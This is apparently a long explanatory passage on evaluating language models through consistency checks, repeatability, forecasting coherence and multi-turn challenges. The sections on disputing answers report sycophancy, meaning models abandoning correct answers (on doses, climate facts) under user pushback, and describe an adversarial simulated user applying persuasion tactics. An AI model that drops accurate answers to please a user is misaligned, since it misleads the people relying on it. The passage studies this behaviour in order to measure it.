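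Gorbett and colleagues can also prove that two models share some errors without knowing any correct answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6. In the other 4, at least one model has rejected the true claim, so the check can't prove that both are wrong. A model that rarely contradicts itself can therefore pass this check and still share many errors with another.

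A classifier trained on the models' activations to find the individual errors had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar types of claim, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, and an ordinary classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than either. Shared errors apparently have no signature that only a comparison of two models would reveal. An evaluator can look for them with the best available detector of falsehood, but it will probably miss many on a new subject.

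### Repeatable answers about security and surveys

Current models often give much the same answer each time. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for advice that people had sent to chatbots and put each to five models ten times, in separate conversations. Three models then graded the responses from 1 to 10 against a checklist for each question. To measure consistency, the researchers extracted the passages relevant to the checklist and tested whether those from different runs entailed each other. They counted a question as consistently answered if the average entailment score was above 0.5.

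| Model | Consistently answered | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT 5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model but gave the worst answers. For example, it claimed that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts, which Google's own guide contradicts.

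Good scores did not guarantee consistent answers either. Asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both responses scored 9 or more. A grader who sees one response at a time cannot notice the contradiction, and a response can satisfy a checklist while making a false claim that the checklist doesn't cover. The commercial models could search the web, so some differences between runs may come from the pages they found. The 0.5 threshold is also lenient because it applies to an average over 45 pairs of runs, which can hide a few contradictions.

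Repeatability is an especially tempting quality check when a model stands in for people, because the real answers may not be available. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individuals would vote. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-represented group.

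In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 people from a 2022 American survey, and asked how each person had answered questions about vaccines. The people's real answers were available for comparison. Across ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The low temperature of 0.2 favours repetition, though GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one question at the same setting.

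On that question, whether vaccines are safe, Claude predicted that 34 percent of respondents would disagree, but only 4 percent did. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.97 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for a simple statistical model using the same six facts about each person. Gemini's average prediction was almost exactly right, but it put 63 percent of respondents in a single category and 1 percent in the neutral category, which 26 percent had chosen.

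## Asking related questions and checking that the answers fit together

Asking a different question about the same facts can sometimes expose a mistake that the model repeats every time it is asked the original question. Suppose a chatbot recommends two 200 mg dorvanol tablets every eight hours, and in a separate conversation gives the maximum daily dose as 600 mg. Two tablets every eight hours come to 1,200 mg a day, so at least one answer is wrong. A reader can notice the contradiction without knowing the safe dose, but can't tell from it which answer to reject.

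Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general principle in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a set of questions is related in a known way, the true answers must be related in a matching way, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" develops the method for questions whose answers nobody can grade, and tests it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. A person can't tell whether Leela has judged a difficult position correctly. But if a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board can't change who is winning. In 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, rotating the board changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

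A violation proves an error only if the correct answers must satisfy the relation being checked. Two questions that look equivalent may differ in a detail, in which case different answers could both be right. A model that passes every check may still be wrong, as Fluri and colleagues stress.

### The same question in different words

The simplest related questions are ones that mean the same thing. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as the one between a person and their birthplace. According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), the consistency test uses only relations with a single correct answer and makes the model choose from a fixed list. A changed answer therefore can't be a synonym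 or a second correct answer.

A common score is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If four of five wordings give "Lima" and one gives "Cusco", six of the ten pairs agree, so the score is 60 percent.

Elazar and co-authors found that consistency was generally low in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa and ALBERT did better than BERT on other tasks but were less consistent. All three models predate chatbots and only fill in blanks, so their scores are now of historical interest.

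Which words are changed can matter more than how many rewordings are tried. Fluri and colleagues tested a small model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed its prediction. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

### Negation and reversal

An evaluator can test negation by asking "Is 1,200 mg of dorvanol a day safe?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is 1,200 mg of dorvanol a day unsafe?" A model that tends to say yes is likely to contradict itself by answering yes to both. If the evaluator asked only one of the questions, the model would appear to have a definite answer.

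Reversal swaps the two things a fact connects. If Mary is Tom's mother, then Tom is Mary's son. Berglund and co-authors (2023) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time.

This is mostly a gap in recall, not a contradiction. The training text probably mentions a film star's mother mainly in articles about the star, so her name is a poor cue for recalling his. The model contradicts itself only if it names somebody else or denies the relationship. An evaluator can test for that by putting both names in the question. GPT-4 is now very old, and a model with a search tool can look up either name, so the 33 percent figure is weak evidence about current chatbots.

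### New names and numbers in a maths problem

Changing the numbers in a maths problem changes its answer but not the method for solving it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. The template also supplies the correct answer to each version, so this test measures accuracy directly.

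Another set of questions adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
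|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names in a problem affected models' accuracy less than changing the numbers. They concluded that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They also suspected that some test problems had leaked into the training data.

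The evidence from the new names and numbers is weak. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that every model's score fell, but their table shows Llama 3 8B and o1-mini scoring slightly higher. With only 100 original problems, small differences could also be due to chance. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the study as an example of how to apply basic statistics to model evaluations. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, though they defend their own test.

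Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and adjusted for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. Chance would produce about one such result in 20, so some of the models probably had a real weakness. But the new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. This difference explained the significance in half of the remaining cases.

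The irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect, but they may not have been irrelevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may want them left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with added clauses, so the post used 945 new ones written by Opus. Accuracy dropped on these much as it had on the original problems. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the new clauses truly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount for 50 or more items when the customer buys fewer. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

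That is good evidence that the original test no longer exposes a general failure to ignore irrelevant facts. The result may slightly overstate the models' ability, because a model chose which clauses to keep and could have thrown out the ones that models find hard. Of the two models that sorted the clauses, one kept 12 percent and the other kept 36 percent, but the drop disappeared with either selection.

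### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until 2035, but its probabilities must already be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a party a 0.60 probability of winning an election and a 0.55 probability of not winning. Someone who treated these as fair prices would pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the party wins and 0.55 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet pays out, so they would spend 1.15, get back 1, and lose 0.15 whoever wins. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, they would lose money by selling both bets at those prices.

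Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for every wording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, a world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
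| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on everything except Bayes' rule. The scoring may partly explain this exception. On the negation check, the probabilities must be off by 0.2 to reach the threshold score of 0.2. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 reaches the same threshold. When the researchers asked identical questions four times, random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

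They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, which made it more consistent on negation but not overall. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent and Bayes violations from 58.8 to 68.6 percent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten checks on a common scale, the profit that a trader could be certain of making. The trader deals with a forecaster that changes its price after each trade. For an event with probability a and its negation with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

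−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With starting prices of 0.60 and 0.55, the trader's profit is 0.023. The trader sells both bets to the forecaster until the prices fall to about 0.526 and 0.474, which add up to 1. The profit is less than 0.15, the amount by which the starting prices together exceed 1, because the forecaster lowers its prices as it buys.

An error of the same size scores higher on this scale when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 miss the required total of 1 by 0.10 and give a profit of 0.010, while probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss it by the same amount but give a profit of 0.057.

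Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58 percent of questions from prediction markets and 52 percent of questions based on news articles. This threshold is much stricter than a gap of 0.2, so the figures don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.

### Does inconsistency predict bad forecasts?

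The events in these questions took place after the models' training data ended but before the test was run, so Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's consistency with its accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster that always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, so a high number means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

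| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For comparison, errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so the ten checks together were only slightly more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The checks on conditional probabilities did considerably better. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the answers were from those of a simulated consistent forecaster, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

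A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50 percent passes seven of the ten checks. It passes the negation check because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and the paraphrase check because its answer never changes. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks it fails also had the highest correlations on the news questions, so this example helps explain why the checks differ.

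The correlations come from a small group of models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. These correlations show that consistency can help rank forecasters, but not that it can identify which of a single forecaster's forecasts are bad.

Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers with the prices a trader would have left behind, as in the move from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.526 and 0.474. The new answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. For example, if the party's true chance of winning was 0.60, moving the forecast to 0.526 made it less accurate.

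### Follow-up questions about a claim

Fixed rules suit probabilities better than ordinary prose. For a claim in prose, a second model can generate the related questions, a method Cohen and co-authors (2023) called cross-examination. This second model, the examiner, receives the first model's claim and generates questions about its details, with follow-up questions if needed. It then decides whether the replies contradict the claim. For dorvanol, the questions might cover how many milligrams a tablet contains, how many tablets an adult can take in a day, and what counts as an overdose. The examiner requests information without telling the first model that it is wrong, because that would make it more likely to retract the claim.

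Cohen and co-authors found that, on questions with known answers, the method detected false claims better than simpler methods such as asking the model whether it was sure. Fluri and colleagues describe the contradictions it finds as "soft" because they depend on the examiner's interpretation rather than on a rule that must hold. The examiner can also miss an error if it has learned the same falsehood, and a model that can see its earlier claim can generate false details that match it.

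Chain-of-verification, which Dhuliawala and co-authors at Meta proposed in 2023, deals with the last problem by hiding the claim from the model during checking. The model writes a draft and a list of questions that would check it, answers each question without seeing the draft, and then rewrites the draft to fit those answers. For instance, a model asked for politicians born in New York may list Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, it may correctly answer Chicago, and it can then remove her from the list.

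In their experiments with list questions like this one, about 17 percent of the names that Llama 65B listed were correct, but it answered about 70 percent of the separate checking questions correctly. Chain-of-verification raised the share of correct names to 36 percent. It reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Llama 65B is an old model, but the reason for the improvement is general. A model may get a fact wrong while writing a list and still answer a separate question about it correctly. If it gives the same wrong answer to the separate question, the check will confirm the mistake.

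### Explaining a concept and using it

A model's definition of a concept should also fit with how the model applies it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to write text that followed it. When asked whether its words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way that people don't, and could then answer the keystone questions correctly anyway. They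 call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write its own and edit existing ones. The models failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27 percent of the examples, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

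Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify it as one or the other. This test needs no answer key. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o's answers conflicted 32 percent of the time, while those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, conflicted only 1.5 percent of the time. The average over nine models was 11 percent.

One objection is that a definition is too easy a keystone. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understood it. In reply, the researchers added correct classifications to the keystone and found that models that passed the longer test did only modestly better afterwards. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. This is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90 percent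 of the time would get ten in a row only 35 percent of the time.

People might also fail the same tasks, since many who can define a sonnet could not write a good one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, no one who understood the concept would make. This is weaker evidence than giving people the tasks and counting their errors. Without that comparison, their claim that models misunderstand in nonhuman ways is plausible but unproven. Even if people would make the same mistakes, a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they would then apply the concept correctly.

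### Usable routes and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that gives good directions has learned the map in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained models from scratch on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of moves such as north or southwest. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks around the city. All produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

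Nearly every individual move was also legal, but that proves little. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore tested whether the models' answers were consistent with each other. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves should be possible from there. A model with the true map would score 1 on this test. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added mistakes to correct routes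 at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so a few random mistakes could not explain the result.

Detours exposed the weakness in practice. When each move had a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74 percent of the time when three-quarters of the moves were replaced.

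Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had incoherent maps. The main objection is that a model can have an accurate map and still navigate badly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from these activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection in the model's map, the model chose the right move for the new position in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with 8 percent when they used a random intersection.

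Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's failures to losing track of its position, especially late in a long ride when the destination was still far away. The tests produced many more such rides than the training data contained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already shortened the test journeys so that poor long-range planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map. When Beckmann's team repeatedly gave the model its current position, its score on the test with two routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still short of 1, so some of the inconsistency remained.

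Inconsistent answers therefore prove that something went wrong, but not that the model lacks the knowledge. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* (Communications of the ACM), the philosopher Ben Levinstein suggests that language models combine partial models of the world with shallower rules of thumb. The taxi models differ in how much of a map they have. Beckmann and colleagues' defence applies to the random-walk model, but in the shortest-route model, which gave the most impressive directions, they could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of the intersections.

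## Disputing an answer over several turns

A cross-examiner asks for details without telling the model that it is wrong, but an evaluator can also dispute the answer openly. Suppose a chatbot correctly gives the maximum daily dose of dorvanol as 600 mg, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right," without offering any evidence. If the chatbot apologises and changes the dose to 1,200 mg, it has replaced a correct answer with a false one, which researchers call collapse.

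When a user disputes an answer, a model may change it because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval can encourage this tendency. But a model may also change an answer because it had low confidence in it to begin with, and sometimes the change is justified.

### Counting changes in both directions

The test goes back to two papers from 2023. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka et al.) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a question, is challenged and answers again. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) showed that AI assistants can favour agreement with the user over the truth.

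In the basic test, an evaluator records the model's first answer, challenges it without adding evidence, and asks for a final answer in the same format. The evaluator then counts the right answers that became wrong and the wrong answers that became right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After the challenge, it changes 8 of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 3 of its 20 wrong answers. Its accuracy falls by only 5 points, although 11 answers changed.

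Every model in the FlipFlop experiment was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. In the example, the model changed 15 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. But 8 of the 11 answers it changed were right at first, because far more of its first answers were right than wrong, so a user who took a changed answer as a sign that the first was wrong would usually be mistaken here.

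How far accuracy falls depends heavily on the wording of the challenge and on the task. Laban and colleagues found that the most effective wording lowered accuracy almost three times as much as the least effective one. Accuracy also fell almost eight times as much on a task about legal contracts as on one about logical fallacies.

Some answers would have changed without any challenge. To correct for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay each conversation twice, once with the challenge and once with it deleted, and subtract the second rate of changed answers from the first. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to about 26 percent of its answers when nobody had disputed them.

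### Repeated challenges and stationary accuracy

A user may keep asking. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, describe what happens next with a two-state Markov model, in which an answer is either right or wrong and its next state depends only on its current one. Let a be the current accuracy, p the chance that the model leaves a correct answer, and q the chance that it moves from a wrong answer to the correct one. After one more challenge,

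next accuracy = (1 − p)a + q(1 − a)

With p = 0.10 and q = 0.15, a model that starts at 80 percent drops to 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 75 percent. The next challenge takes it to 71.25 percent. The falls get smaller because the model has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to correct. Accuracy settles when the losses equal the gains, at

stationary accuracy = q / (p + q)

which here is 0.15/0.25, or 60 percent. At that point the model still abandons 6 right answers in every 100 at each turn and corrects 6 wrong ones. A model with p = 0.40 and q = 0.60 would also settle at 60 percent, but 48 of its 100 answers would change at every turn. Steady accuracy can therefore hide answers that keep oscillating, and an evaluator should report p and q as well as the stationary figure.

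He and colleagues gave each model one of three follow-ups nine times in a row. The table shows accuracy on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, at the first answer and at its lowest point afterwards.

| Follow-up | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% to 24.6% | 40.7% to 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% to 26.8% | 41.4% to 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% to 19.1% | 41.0% to 29.1% |

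As a control, the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without a follow-up. Its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so repetition alone would not explain the falls.

The starting scores are low because the models had to reply with a single letter and could not show their working. The problems have five options, so guessing would score 20 percent, and many of the abandoned answers were probably close to guesses. But models that reasoned step by step also lost accuracy. In a second experiment, each of five follow-ups came with a reworded version of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku started at about 81 percent on MathQA and fell to 72.5 percent with "Think again" and 50.0 percent with "You are wrong". GPT-4o lost less accuracy on the general knowledge exam MMLU, falling from 89.5 to 84.1 percent with "You are wrong". All four models date from 2024 or early 2025,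 so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, repeated follow-ups raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by about 2 points, from roughly 10 percent. He et al. suggest that the model was switching answers at random. A model that picks blindly among five options turns a correct answer wrong with probability p = 0.8 and a wrong answer correct with probability q = 0.2, so its accuracy settles at 20 percent wherever it starts. A model that starts below 20 percent therefore becomes more accurate without correcting anything by reasoning.

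To test the Markov model, the researchers estimated p and q from 80 percent of the questions and predicted the accuracy on the rest. By the tenth turn of "Think again", the prediction was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. The fit is good over ten turns, but stationary accuracy is an extrapolation far beyond them. For Gemini with "Are you sure?", the formula gives a stationary accuracy of 25.8 percent, although the measured accuracy never fell below 36.4 percent.

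The extrapolation is risky because the formula uses the same p for every correct answer. Suppose that a model never corrects its errors, that half of its correct answers each have a 20 percent chance of being abandoned per turn, and that it never abandons the other half. It loses 10 percent of its correct answers on the first turn. With p = 0.10, the formula predicts that 35 percent of them will survive ten challenges and that eventually none will, but 55 percent survive ten challenges and the model never abandons half. Stationary accuracy is more useful for comparing models under the same challenge than for predicting accuracy at the end of a long conversation.

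### An audit of climate answers

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published an audit of language models' answers about climate change. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story, puts the best models' accuracy on textbook-style questions at 88 to 96 percent. The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence.

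Every model gave way on some answers, and some could be pushed into endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement. (Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, applies the eight in ten to the models instead of the changed answers, which conflicts with the finding that all 15 gave way.)

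If the models started at about 90 percent accuracy, a fall of 33 points means they abandoned more than a third of their correct answers. By this rough calculation, simple disagreement would account for most of that, or nearly three in ten of the correct answers. Most of the changes came before the researchers offered any fabricated evidence, which helps answer the objection that a model might reasonably give some weight to an invented study it can't look up.

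The audit disputed only correct answers, so every change it counted made an answer worse. It can't show whether the same models would have accepted a true correction.

### Twenty-five turns of argument

Scripted challenges may underestimate what a determined user can do. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who is certain of something false. In conversations of up to 25 turns, it read each reply, chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. Its instructions did not allow it to concede.

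Another instance of Claude Sonnet 5 scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 (most firmly) to 0. A reply scored 0, which counted as collapse, only if the model stated the falsehood in its own voice as generally true. The table gives the results for 100 questions that rest on a false assumption. The collapse figures include questions where the model never stated the correct position, even in its first reply.

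| Model | Wrong from the start | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

A five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses. In a second set of 100 questions, the user assumed a stereotype was true, and the models resisted better. By turn 25, collapse rates ranged from 20 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 62 percent for Gemini. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, but that no equivalent training teaches them to defend a fact against a persistent user.

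DeepSeek collapsed within five turns on 50 percent of the false-assumption questions when the simulated user adapted its challenges to the model's answers, compared with 20 percent when the challenges came from an earlier benchmark's fixed scripts. Emotional appeals seemed especially effective. The model's position weakened on 44.3 percent of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6 percent of those with plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

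Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so these rates come from a severe test rather than ordinary use. The judging is also imperfect. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was one of the models tested, and a person who labelled 100 of the replies agreed with it on 88.

### What happens after a collapse

A model that gives in may correct itself as soon as the user asks again, or it may repeat the false answer for the rest of the conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) introduces a procedure called Knowledge Answer Divergence to distinguish the two cases.

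The model must first correctly answer a factual question asked in two wordings. The evaluator then pushes one false answer over four turns, with a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. When the model first adopts the false answer, the evaluator saves the conversation. Every later test starts from a copy of that conversation, so one test can't influence another. For instance, one test asks the question again in the same conversation, and another asks it in a new one.

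Dutta and colleagues began with 1,500 questions. Two of their models collapsed at similar rates but then behaved very differently:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly in both wordings | 67 | 313 |
| Collapsed | 62 (92.5%) | 300 (95.8%) |
| Then correct in the same conversation | 62 (100%) | 24 (8.0%) |
| Then correct in a new conversation | 54 (87.1%) | 267 (89.0%) |

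A test that stopped at the collapse would have rated the two models about equally. When asked again in the same conversation, DeepSeek always returned to the correct answer, while Llama seldom did. Failing to recover doesn't necessarily mean repeating the false answer, though. In a related experiment on 126 collapses from several models, 58 of the replies were not correct, but only 20 of those endorsed the false answer, while 36 abstained or hedged. (The DeepSeek model's lower score in a new conversation is partly an artefact. In three of its eight failures it gave the right answer in a full sentence, which the strict grading program rejected.)

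The two kinds of conversation worded their questions differently, which could explain part of Llama's recovery. The researchers ran another experiment on 46 of its collapses, changing only the text before the final question. With the full conversation, Llama answered 16 of the 46 correctly. It answered 42 correctly when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, and 41 when they removed it entirely. The final question told the model to disregard any prior claims in all three versions, so that instruction was much less effective than removing the text.

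Whether a model repeats a false answer also depends on how the earlier conversation presents the false claim. Of 167 collapses from several models, 70 led to the false answer again when the history asserted the claim, compared with 13 when the history quoted it as unverified.

In the same experiment, the edited history had no statistically reliable effect on the Qwen and DeepSeek models. An earlier run with Llama's full conversation had produced 7 correct answers instead of 16, so even the Llama figures depend on how the model was run. The models in the main study were compressed and had at most 9 billion parameters. None of them answered more than 21 percent of the questions correctly in both wordings, so the results cover a narrow selection of facts. The researchers also checked 690 test items by hand and found only 457 fully sound, though Llama's gap between the two kinds of conversation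 remained large when they reran the test on 300 checked questions.

Larger models showed no such gap. Across six of them, including GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B, the researchers recorded 87 collapses. The models then answered correctly in 79 of these cases in the same conversation and in 75 in a new one. Starting a new chat is therefore a sensible precaution with some models, but it does not help with all of them.

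### Why a model changes its answer

One possible cause of a changed answer is uncertainty, which an evaluator can measure beforehand by sampling the same question many times. Huang and Zhang asked ten models for 21 verdicts on each of 240 short moral scenarios. A user's mildly worded opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often when a model's samples had been divided than when all 21 had agreed. But uncertainty did not explain all the changes. Even where all of Claude Sonnet 5's samples agreed, the opposing opinion raised its rate of change by 17.5 points, though it had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

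Models also differ in which kind of challenge affects them more. When the user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than without a challenge, but a mild challenge that proposed no alternative added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, 21.7 points against 13.1. Across the ten models, susceptibility to one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a ranking based on "Are you sure?" is a poor predictor of how models respond to a user who states the opposite opinion.

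Some changes are reasonable because a user's disagreement can be evidence. Suppose a chatbot is 80 percent sure of a dose, and users dispute 10 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. The odds that its answer is right start at 4 to 1. After a user objects, they become

4 × (0.10 / 0.50) = 0.8

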